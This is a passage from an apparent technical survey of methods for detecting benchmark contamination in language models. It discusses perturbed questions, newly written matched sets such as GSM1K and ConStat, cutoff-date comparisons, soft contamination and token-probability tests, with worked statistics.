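The model got 170 original questions right (85 percent) and 150 changed ones (75 percent), a drop of 10 points. The 160 questions with the same result in both forms don't affect the drop. Of the other 40, the model got 30 right only in the original form and 10 right only in the changed form, a difference of 20. If changing the questions had no effect, each of the 40 would be equally likely to go either way, and the difference would have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. So z is 20 / 6.3, or about 3.2. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about once in 600 tests.

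This shows that the model does worse on the changed questions, but not why. Suppose a second model, known not to have trained on the benchmark, drops 6 points on the same questions. The change evidently makes them harder for reasons unrelated to exposure, so exposure can explain only the other 4 points of the first model's drop.

The 4-point difference is also much less certain than the original 10-point drop, which has a standard error of about 3 points. If the second model's drop is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so a 4-point difference could easily be chance. It would take about 950 questions for that difference to equal two standard errors. The second model should also be about as capable as the first, because a model that gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong is likely to show only a small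 drop.

Models known to be unexposed to a benchmark are hard to find, and those older than the benchmark are probably weaker than the model being tested. Many published perturbation results therefore include no comparison with an unexposed model.

### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known test of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and drew 50 versions of each. They ran 25 models on the resulting 50 test sets of 100 questions each. To check the answers, they reviewed by hand any question that fewer than two models got right.

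Scores varied a good deal between the 50 sets. For Gemma2-9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and for Phi-3.5-mini about 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, since only names and numbers differed between sets.

Chance alone would produce much of this spread. If a model has an 80 percent chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points. Among 50 such scores, the highest and lowest will typically be about 18 points apart. The expected spread is narrower if the model gets certain questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, but a gap of 12 or 15 points would still not be surprising.

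For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was above the middle of the 50 new scores, often by more than one standard deviation. If the original set were just another random version of the test, this should happen for about half the models. However, all the models answered the same original questions, so the 21 results are not independent. If the original numbers happened to be slightly easier, most models would benefit. The drop from the original questions to the new versions was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, and larger for the Gemma2-9B and Phi-3 models.

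Changing only the names left the average close to the original score, while changing the numbers lowered it. Memorized answers could explain this pattern, because a new name leaves the answer the same, but so could harder numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges close to the original ones and checked that models could still do the arithmetic, so harder numbers are a less likely explanation here than in *VarBench*.

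Another version of the test added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65 percent for Phi-3-mini.

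These drops are much larger than the others, but they provide little evidence about leaked questions. In school mathematics problems, nearly every number matters, so a model can learn to use them all without having seen any particular test question. For several models, accuracy did not recover even when the prompt included eight worked examples of the same question with different values and no extra clause. Those examples showed the right method, so the continued failures point to brittleness rather than memorization of the item.

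These models are old, and later ones handle simple changes better. Qwen2.5-Math, for instance, scored as well on Lan and colleagues' questions with new numbers as on the GSM8K originals when it could write out its reasoning.

### Same method or different method

A change can keep the original solution method or break it. With 45 cars instead of 36, the ferry question still takes one division and one addition. If the second trip instead carried "a third of the total for both trips", the same steps would give the wrong answer, because the second trip would carry half as many cars as the first. With 36 cars on the first trip, the total would be 54.

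*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of change. Twelve PhD students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and wrote two new versions of each. The original method still solves the "simple" version but not the "hard" one. Both versions stay close to the original wording but have new answers.

Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training split, which developers are free to train on, and 115 came from its test split. Comparing the two groups provides a rough control, because the students changed both in the same way. The table shows accuracy on the originals and the simple versions.

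| Model | Training split, original | Training split, simple | Test split, original | Test split, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 42.7% | 35.4% | 29.6% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8% | 57.3% | 67.0% | 60.0% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

If the simple versions were harder than the originals, accuracy should have dropped on both splits, but for the first three models in the table it dropped only on the training split. MetaMath lost 25 points there, which is very hard to explain without exposure, and its score on the original training problems was mostly inflation.

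Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by a similar amount on both splits. The model may have trained on both, or the changes may have made the problems harder for it. The drop may also be partly chance, since 7 points on the test split is only eight problems. The test split is public, so it is not a guaranteed control for any of these models. There was no clear drop for o1-mini on either split.

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. GPT-4o fell from 67.0 to 39.4 percent, and o1-mini from 94.3 to 78.5 percent. But the students were told to make these problems require more advanced skills, so even a model that had never seen the originals would probably do worse on the hard versions. Because accuracy alone can't separate memorization from difficulty, Huang and colleagues examined the wrong answers.

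### Repeating the old answer

Some wrong answers to a changed question are stronger evidence of memorization than others. If a model is asked the ferry question with 45 cars and gives 58, it has probably made an arithmetic mistake. If it gives 48, the answer to the original question, memorization is a better explanation, because few mistakes starting from 45 would produce exactly that number. Similarly, a model that follows the original solution step by step after the problem has changed gives stronger evidence of memorization than one that makes unrelated errors.

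When a model gives the old answer to a changed question, the evidence of memorization is weaker if someone could easily reach that answer from the new question. In one MATH problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The answer is now 1/36, because the second presenter must be in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12. It may have remembered the original, but a careless reader who had never seen the original could also get 1/12 by overlooking the order.

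Another problem originally asked for all integers that satisfy an equation, and the hard version asked for only the smallest. The correct answer to the hard version was 10, but in 5 of 20 attempts o1-mini gave both 10 and 13. Again, it could have been following the old instruction or just overlooking the new one.

Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models and judged that 8 of o1-mini's (40 percent) and 5 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25 percent) were due to memorization. These attributions are a matter of judgement. Exact repeats of the old answer were less common, making up under 10 percent of errors on the hard versions for all but three of the 18 models. Some repeats may be ordinary mistakes, but there is no measure of how often a model that had not seen the original problems gives the old answer, which would show how many.

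One experiment shows that a known solution can mislead a model. Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt before asking the hard version. This helped models solve some problems, but they failed others they had solved without the example. For the large commercial models, the new failures equalled 18 to 40 percent of the number of errors they had made without the example. Some answers would have changed with any new prompt, so not all of these failures are due to the old solution. Still, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out for most models, although the example contained useful mathematics.

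### Invented people and places

Changing names hardly affected the arithmetic in GSM-Symbolic, but it could matter more in questions about real people and events. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 documents on well-known subjects, mostly from Wikipedia, and prepared 12 questions on each. They then made ten versions of every document with invented names, dates and quantities.

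The replacements had to follow rules so that the documents still made sense. If a text mentions fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in order, and lifespans must be realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them. Almost half the question-answer pairs needed correction, and the work took about 200 hours.

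All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents. Accuracy dropped by 6.5 to 8.1 points on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the document. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, lost 7.8 points.

The models were familiar with the subjects, but the questions were new, so leaked benchmark questions can't explain the drop. An investigator who replaced the names in an old reading benchmark and saw a 7-point drop might conclude that the benchmark had leaked, but *MemoReason* found drops of that size without any leak. The 200-question example needed a baseline of this kind.

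The models were not simply recalling the original facts either. When they got a reasoning question about a fictitious document wrong, they gave the original document's answer only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the time. The invented names might have removed the cue for recalling that answer, so Tighidet and colleagues tested four models with the real names kept and only the numbers and dates changed. The rate stayed between 2.0 and 3.2 percent.

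The cause of the drop is still unclear. Accuracy also fell on questions that only required finding a stated fact, and this fall was significant for six of the nine models, so part of the problem may be reading unfamiliar text. If exposure to the names were responsible, documents with more common names should show larger drops. Olmo 3 7B Think, whose training data is searchable, showed no clear relationship.

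Individual answers also changed in both directions. Of the questions Claude Sonnet 4.6 got right with the real documents, it missed 5.5 percent with the fictitious versions. Of the questions it got right with the fictitious versions, it missed 2.1 percent with the real documents. A single question that a model gets right only in its original form is therefore weak evidence of memorization.

### Riddles without the trick

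In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) combined a perturbation probe with a test of recall. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered each so that it no longer needed a trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The traditional answer is that Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is three days later.

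Nine models answered every riddle ten times, without extended reasoning. On average they got 84.9 percent of the originals right and 50.7 percent of the altered versions. The 100 people who took the same test did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5 percent right compared with 50.5 percent of the originals, so the models' scores are unlikely to have dropped because the altered riddles were harder. In 90.8 percent of their errors on the altered versions, the models treated the riddle as if it still had the trick.

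To test whether memorization was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. For an altered riddle that a model had a 50 percent chance of solving, this would lower the chance to about 43 percent.

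This is better evidence than a drop alone, because it links the drop to memory of the particular item. But recall doesn't explain the whole 34-point gap. Qwen3.5 397B reproduced only one riddle almost word for word, though it paraphrased many others, and its score still fell from 73.5 to 50.7 percent. Of the two models with the most recall, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86.0 percent of the altered riddles right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.6 percent, so a model can recall a riddle well and still answer the altered version correctly.

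Models may also have learned to expect tricks in riddles generally. Many of the altered versions still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests a trick even when there is none, as when a man arrives on Friday and leaves three days later on Monday. Testing models on newly written riddles, with and without tricks, would show how much of the gap comes from this expectation.

### One problem in twelve versions

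Applying several kinds of change to the same problems could help separate their effects. *Beyond Compression* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 competition problems, 60 from the 2025 and 2026 AIME and 40 from the 2023 AMC, an easier competition. Models were given each problem in its original wording, three paraphrases, three versions with rearranged numbers and a new answer, and five translations.

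If a model had memorized only the answers, it should do well on the originals and paraphrases but badly on the versions with new numbers. If it had memorized the exact wording, it should also do worse on the paraphrases. The published results don't allow this comparison, because Li and colleagues wanted to know whether post-training lets models solve more problems or only makes them succeed in fewer attempts. They combined up to 224 attempts across all the versions and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so a model that could only recite the original answer would get full credit.

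Given 16 attempts at each paraphrase, the released Qwen3-8B model solved 90 of the 100 problems in at least one paraphrase and 87 in all three. Results were similar for the versions with new numbers. A model relying mainly on memorized answers would not do this well with new numbers, but allowing 16 attempts can hide a moderate drop in single-attempt accuracy.

The translated problems show that accuracy can drop for reasons unrelated to memorization. With one attempt per problem, the released Qwen3-4B model got 69.2 percent right in English, 68.9 percent in Spanish and 31.4 percent in Swahili, probably because it is worse at Swahili. An investigator who had tested only Swahili might have mistaken the drop for evidence that the model had memorized the English originals.

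Li and colleagues also trained models on 200 problems, up to 20 times each, and tried to detect this training with other methods. Tests based on token probabilities separated the trained problems from unseen ones with an AUROC of at most 0.65, and for one model the AUROC was already 0.65 before the extra training. If exposure this heavy is hard to detect with these tests, they can't reliably show whether memorization caused a drop in performance.

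### Problems with no original

Wu and colleagues went further and removed the original question. Their random-reward experiments used RandomCalculation problems, which are arithmetic expressions that a program assembles at random. The program starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and their squares, cubes and fractions, and joins them with the four basic operations. There are 20 sets of 1,000 problems, with 1 to 20 steps.

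A model is very unlikely to have seen a particular ten-step expression before, but it may have seen some of the shortest problems. There are only about 40,000 ways to combine two whole numbers from 0 to 100 in one operation, and a large training set will contain many of them. In the chat format, the Qwen2.5 models performed worse as the number of steps rose, as one would expect if they were calculating rather than reciting answers.

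Generated problems can be awkward to score. One five-step example is 45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81², and its answer is 8586.00036544592. A model that ignored the whole middle term would get 8586, which is wrong if the answer has to match exactly. For training, Wu and colleagues instead used a score based on closeness. If a is the model's answer, b is the true one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

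r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1).

Under this rule, 8586 scores 0.9998 out of 1, although the model has skipped most of the work.

A larger limitation is that RandomCalculation has no original questions to compare the results with, so it can't show how much of a MATH-500 score is inflated.

### Exposure without a drop

A model that has trained on a benchmark can do just as well on the changed questions. The simplest reason is that it can solve them anyway, as Qwen2.5-Math could with the GSM8K questions it had trained on. The probe then correctly shows that exposure has not noticeably inflated the score, but it fails to detect the exposure itself.

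Exposure can also improve performance on the changed versions. When Huang and colleagues put an original problem and its solution in the prompt, nearly all models did better on the simple version. Training on the original could have the same effect. Suppose a model would get 60 percent on both versions without exposure, and training on the originals raises it to 85 percent on those and 80 percent on the changed ones. The drop between versions is 5 points, but exposure has added 25 points to the benchmark score. The other 20 points count as inflation unless they carry over to fresh questions that don't follow the same templates, and the perturbation probe can't test that. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave open whether to call such an improvement contamination or learning.

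The changed questions can also leak. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, so anyone can generate thousands of versions. A developer might train on these deliberately, or by accident if someone else has put them in a public dataset. New numbers in the same template would then be almost as familiar to the model as the old ones.

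## Abstraction: writing new questions that test the same skill

The abstraction probe avoids shared templates by comparing the benchmark with newly written questions that need the same skill. If a model does better on the benchmark, the difference is an estimate of score inflation, provided that:

1. The new questions test the same skill.
2. A model that had seen neither set would find them equally hard.
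3. The model has not trained on the new questions or on equivalents of them.

Writing new questions takes a lot of work, but comparing a question with its rewording can miss most of the inflation. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, trained four models on the original wording of 100 GSM8K questions. Accuracy on those questions rose 25 points more than on questions left out of the training. Accuracy also rose by 19 points on rewordings that the models had never seen. A paraphrase probe would therefore detect only about 6 of the 25 points, whereas new questions of equal difficulty should reveal all of them. They estimate that a paraphrase probe misses 76 percent of the effect, but the 95 percent interval is wide, from 50 to 113 percent.

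### How GSM1K matched GSM8K

The best-known use of this probe dates from 2024. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, created GSM1K, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check them. The work had four steps:

1. Define the skill. Every problem had to need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and have a positive whole number as its answer.
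2. Draft the problems. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new one with the same number. The rules banned chatbots and paraphrases of the examples.
3. Check the answers. Another person solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed a final quality review.
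4. Match the difficulty. The new answers tended to be slightly larger numbers, which models find harder, so the team dropped problems until the spread of answer sizes resembled GSM8K's.

Zhang, Da and colleagues then tested how well GSM1K matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1K problem picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. In a timed test, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1K problems in 15 minutes. The standard error of that difference is about 0.4 problems, or a tenth of the average, so the test could fail to detect a modest difference in difficulty.

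Testing models trained on data from before GSM8K is a more direct check, because two sets can be equally hard for people but not for models. Few such models exist, and they are weak. The largest GPT-2 model solved 0.9 percent of GSM8K and 0.7 percent of GSM1K, and scores that low can't show whether one set is harder. More reassuringly, several capable models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did slightly better on GSM1K.

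New questions also have to stay out of training data. An investigator should search public text for copies, since two people can easily write the same school problem independently. Scale kept GSM1K private and promised to release it by June 2025. It also held back a few extra problems, because testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

### What GSM1K found

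The table gives accuracy for 7 of the 63 models. The last column shows the gap with a different prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1K | Gap in points | Gap, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
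| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 39.1% | 36.4% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

The largest gap was 8 points and the median was 1.7. The drop was more than two standard errors for 17 models, and chance would produce only one or two drops that large. Some models' GSM8K scores were therefore inflated, though not by much, and even Phi-2 solved half of the new problems.

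The prompt can strongly affect the results. DeepSeek-Math scored 18.7 percent on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0 percent with the other, probably because the scoring program could not parse its answers under the standard prompt. The gap between its scores on the original and new questions also changed sign. A gap that persists under both prompts, like Math-Shepherd's, is much better evidence.

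To test whether memorization explained the gaps, Zhang, Da and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K test set, summing the log probabilities of its tokens and dividing by the number of characters. Models that gave the test set a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). This figure is labeled r² in the paper's abstract but given as the correlation itself in the main text. If the main text is right, the probabilities account for only about 13 percent of the variation in the models' ranking by gap.

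The exceptions suggest that the gaps also have other causes. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but gave the test text a fairly low probability. It was trained with a reward model that scores solution steps, and Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models gave the text a high probability but showed hardly any gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

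The strongest models of 2024 showed almost no gap. Their developers may have filtered the data better, or the models may have been able to solve the problems anyway. The second explanation fits the Mistral family. Only its largest model had no gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

### A twin for TruthfulQA

Some benchmarks are impossible to recreate. TruthfulQA discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, therefore wrote new questions only for an unfiltered part of TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions. They accepted the new set after four tests failed to distinguish it from the old one. In one test, people tried to pick the new question out of three and succeeded 31 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. In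 another, three models that predate TruthfulQA scored about the same on both sets.

Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 newer models, and some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 11.1 for GPT-4.

Failing to find a difference in difficulty does not show that there is none. For two of the three older models, the uncertainty in the comparison was 7 or 8 points either way, so a mismatch of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed, although it would probably not explain a gap of 16 points. The gap also does not prove the paper's stronger claim that developers "will game evaluations", because accidental exposure could produce the same gap.

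Matching a second set of questions to a benchmark is far easier before the benchmark comes out. An author who writes 2,000 questions and keeps a random 1,000 private has two sets that differ only by chance. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that every new benchmark come with a matched twin, and cites GSM1K as an example of the effort needed to make one afterwards. A private twin will stay useful for longer, because a published one can leak too.

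### Letting models write the questions

Language models can write new questions at a small fraction of GSM1K's cost. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write about 1,000 for each of four benchmarks, varying the examples in the prompt to make the questions more varied. They warn that these questions may have more wrong answers and are probably easier for the model that wrote them. An investigator should therefore not use GPT-4 Turbo's questions to audit GPT-4 Turbo.

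Matching the difficulty of the old questions is also a problem for newer sets. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* reports that models had low rates of guessing hidden answer options, which suggests that they had not memorized the generated questions. This does not show that the generated questions are as hard as the old ones.

### ConStat: correcting for difficulty with other models

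Dekoninck and colleagues' method, ConStat, does not need two equally hard sets. It uses other models to estimate how a score on one set translates into a score on the other:

1. Run a group of reference models, plus a program that guesses at random, on the suspect benchmark and on a comparison set.
2. Rank the scores on each set separately. Pair the highest with the highest, the next with the next, and so on, and fit a smooth curve through the pairs.
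3. Use the curve to convert the audited model's score on the comparison set into an expected score on the benchmark.
4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one to get the excess.
5. Repeat the calculation with random resamples of the models and questions, and work out from the spread whether chance could explain the excess.

Suppose four reference models score 30, 45, 60 and 75 percent on the comparison set, and 15, 25, 37 and 55 percent on the benchmark. The audited model scores 60 percent on the comparison set and 72 percent on the benchmark. Based on the reference models, a model with 60 percent on the comparison set should score about 37 percent on the benchmark, so the excess is 35 points. Subtracting the audited model's two scores gives only 12 points because it ignores how much harder the benchmark is.

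ConStat's comparison set can contain rewordings, new questions of the same type, or a different benchmark for the same skill. To test the method, Dekoninck and colleagues trained 61 models on benchmark questions or rewordings of them. With new questions as the comparison set, ConStat detected 98 percent of the models. The best rival method detected 71 percent, even with a threshold tuned on clean data. ConStat's estimates of the score inflation were also close to the true values. All 61 models were contaminated, so this test measures power but not the false-positive rate.

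Among the GSM8K models that ConStat could detect with reworded questions, the estimated score inflation was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as with reworded ones. This is consistent with *CleanScore*'s conclusion that much of the inflation survives rewording.

Public models mostly scored 3 to 9 points higher on the original benchmarks than on new questions. The gap was 6.6 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC and about 6 points for Yi-34B on both ARC and HellaSwag. On GSM8K, it was about 9 points for each of the top three 7-billion-parameter models from a popular public leaderboard. Developers had submitted thousands of models to that leaderboard, so choosing the ones with the highest scores could have contributed to the gap.

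ConStat and GSM1K give different results for some models. ConStat estimated Mistral-7B's excess on GSM8K at 8.3 points, but the model's gap on GSM1K was 2.7 points, small enough to be chance. Phi-2 had a clear gap on GSM1K, but ConStat found no significant excess when comparing its GSM8K score with its score on questions written by GPT-4 Turbo. The two methods used questions from different writers, and ConStat measures inflation relative to other models. An audit that relies on a single set of new questions can therefore flag the wrong model.

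Results are even harder to interpret when the comparison set is less similar to the original benchmark. Phi-2's excess on GSM8K was 36 points when measured against MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. But MathQA is multiple-choice, and Dekoninck and colleagues had models answer it immediately, whereas they let models write out their working on GSM8K. Much of the 36 points may come from this difference in format, because Phi-2's developers had trained it to reason in writing.

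### What the performance definition leaves out

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination by its effect on performance. This definition suits people choosing between models, because an inflated score misleads them whatever its cause. It is also hard for developers to evade. Rewording leaked questions defeats many detectors, but a developer can only remove the gap between scores on old and new questions by making the model better at the new ones.

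ConStat's definition is less useful to a developer who wants to fix the problem. A developer whose training data contains leaked questions needs a better filter, but one who has repeatedly used the benchmark to choose between versions of a model needs a separate set of questions for making those choices. ConStat could still label a model "contaminated" after its developer had removed every test question from the data, and the developer couldn't tell from the result what to change.

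Comparing a model with reference models also can't detect score inflation that they all share. If every reference model gained 10 points from leaked questions, an audited model with the same gain would score exactly as predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues reply that relative scores are enough for choosing a model. But someone who wants to know whether a model can do a job at all needs more than relative scores.

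### Questions from before and after the cutoff

Exams and programming contests supply new questions without any extra work. An investigator can compare a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A drop after the cutoff suggests that the older questions, or discussions of them, were in the training data. Models showed such a drop on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated contest problems.

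Accuracy may drop on later questions because they are harder. Testing models with different training cutoffs helps rule this out, because leakage should make the drop begin at a different date for each model, while harder questions should lower every model's accuracy from the same date.

The absence of a drop is also hard to interpret. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from 20,277 mathematics and physics papers, published between May 2023 and June 2025, into 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions. Eight models averaged 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after the cutoff than on questions from earlier papers. The paper gives a p-value of 0.01 for this rise, but it treats 16 averages as independent even though the models answered the same questions. Newer papers may also have produced easier questions.

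The result changed when the questions kept the papers' own wording. Zhang, Dev and colleagues removed five terms from each abstract and asked models to fill in the blanks. On 400 of the papers, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff, a drop that chance could explain. On papers from an earlier study, three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower.

When o4-mini rewrote 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same program would still solve them, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop in accuracy from older to newer problems. The new wording may have stopped the models from recalling the older problems, which would lower accuracy on those, or it may have made the newer problems easier to understand, which would raise accuracy on those. An investigator should therefore report the change in accuracy on each group as well as the gap between them.

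Zhang, Dev and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of recall in OLMo 2 7B, whose training data is public. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if one training document had been given more weight. For questions about 40 papers in the training data, they ranked 10,000 training documents by influence. The source paper ranked first for 77.5 percent of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5 percent of the rewritten ones. Part of this gap would be expected even without any difference in memory, because a question that quotes most of an abstract resembles the paper it came from. Still, a model can have trained on the source of every question and show no drop, and Zhang, Dev and colleagues explicitly do not treat the absence of a drop as evidence of clean data.

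### Equivalent questions in the training data

Even if a new question is private, well matched and written after the cutoff, the training data may contain another question that works the same way. Spiesberger and colleagues call this soft contamination. It is the hardest problem for the abstraction probe because it undermines the third condition even when the investigator has done everything right.

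Researchers measured how often equivalents of benchmark items appear in Olmo 3's post-training data and in a 1 percent sample of its earlier training data. For each item, a program found the training texts closest in meaning, and a language model judged whether they were equivalent to it. The latest version of their paper reports at least one equivalent for every MBPP task and for 76 percent of CodeForces problems.

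The MBPP figure is more reliable than the CodeForces figure. About 40 percent of the close matches sampled for MBPP counted as equivalent, far more than the judge's errors could explain. For CodeForces, the judge examined the top 100 matches for each problem, and the problem counted if the judge accepted any of them. If the judge wrongly accepted 1.4 percent of pairs and its errors were independent, about 76 percent of problems would count even if none had a real equivalent. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of pairs, although a stronger model then reviewed the acceptances. Undercounting is also likely, because the judge missed some true equivalents and most of the earlier training data was not searched.

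Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by training Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of half of a benchmark's items, then testing it on both halves and on a related benchmark. One of the benchmarks was MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories.

| Training material | Before training | Half with copies or equivalents | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
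| MuSR equivalents | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| MBPP equivalents | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |
| MBPP exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| ZebraLogic paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |

The abstraction probe would work well on the model trained on exact copies of MBPP, because that model's accuracy is 14 points lower on the other half. It would fail on the MuSR model, because training raised the scores on both halves by about 22 points. That model would score about the same on a well-matched set of new MuSR puzzles as on the other half, so the probe would show no gap. Training on texts that were only about similar subjects did not produce the 22-point gain.

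The more closely new questions match the benchmark, the more the same practice raises models' scores on both, so the comparison misses soft contamination. But with a looser match, the comparison increasingly reflects differences in difficulty and format, as with Phi-2 and MathQA. GSM1K's writers worked from GSM8K examples, so we can learn little from its small gaps about how much models had gained from practising problems of that type.

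Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a smaller dose, replacing 500 of 10,000 training examples with equivalents of MuSR items, four for each of 125 items. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the remaining MuSR items than models trained without the equivalents. They call this dose realistic, but that is debatable. The rate of 4 in 10,000 per item comes from MBPP, while the search found no equivalents of MuSR items, and one training example in 20 was a MuSR puzzle. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without equivalents got worse during training.

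Developers still rely on text filters, although these miss most equivalent questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes searching training documents for eight-token sequences that also appear in benchmark items.

### When practice is leakage

Angulo and colleagues argue that whether practice on similar questions counts as leakage depends on the ability the score is meant to measure. Practice on MuSR puzzles does not make a developer's claim that a model can solve them false, but it matters if the developer cites the score as evidence of general reasoning, because the skill may not extend beyond puzzles of that kind.

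Results on related benchmarks help distinguish the two. Training on MBPP equivalents raised accuracy on HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, by almost 12 points, which suggests that the model learned to program better. Training on exact copies looks more like leakage, because it did not help on HumanEval. The MuSR gains did not carry over to True Detective, a set of mystery stories, but this is weak evidence because the stories may have been too hard for any improvement to show. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on them, and guessing would give about 24.

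Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers may now want to train on every common task, so that few users ask for anything unfamiliar. If that works, people may not care whether the model generalizes far beyond its training data. The researchers answer that developers who do this should say so, because a benchmark score then describes performance on familiar kinds of task, which may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. For the same reason, they recommend reporting each benchmark score alongside the score on a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance.

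## Evidence from token probabilities, question order and planted marks

The four black-box probes evaluate the text a model writes. Other tests instead check for traces of the benchmark in the model's token probabilities, its internal activations, or its response to a mark that the benchmark's creator planted. Most of these tests need at least grey-box access, which most commercial models don't offer, but some of them control the false-positive rate much better.

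### Loss and Min-K% Prob

Training makes the training text more probable, so an unusually high probability suggests exposure. The simplest measure is the average loss. If a text has N tokens, and the model gives token i a probability of pᵢ after reading the tokens before it, then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A low loss on a text counts as evidence that the model saw it in training. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) proposed a variant of this test called Min-K% Prob, which averages the log probabilities of only the k percent least probable tokens. Shi, Ajith and colleagues reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a seen text contains fewer. They set k to 20 after trying several values.

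Suppose two texts have ten tokens each. In text A, eight tokens have a probability of 0.9 and two have 0.01. In text B, eight have 0.4 and two have 0.25. The average loss per token is about 1.01 for both, so it can't separate them. Min-K% Prob, with K set to 20, averages the log probabilities of only the two least probable tokens, which gives −4.61 for A and −1.39 for B. B's score is higher, so the method ranks it as more likely to have been in the training data.

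Both measures flag predictable text as memorized. Any capable model gives a high probability to "How many cars does it carry in all?", whether or not it trained on the ferry question. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% Prob tends to flag unseen text made of common words. Some tests are meant to correct for this by subtracting the loss under another model, dividing by the text's compressed size (the zlib test), or comparing the text with slightly altered versions of itself.

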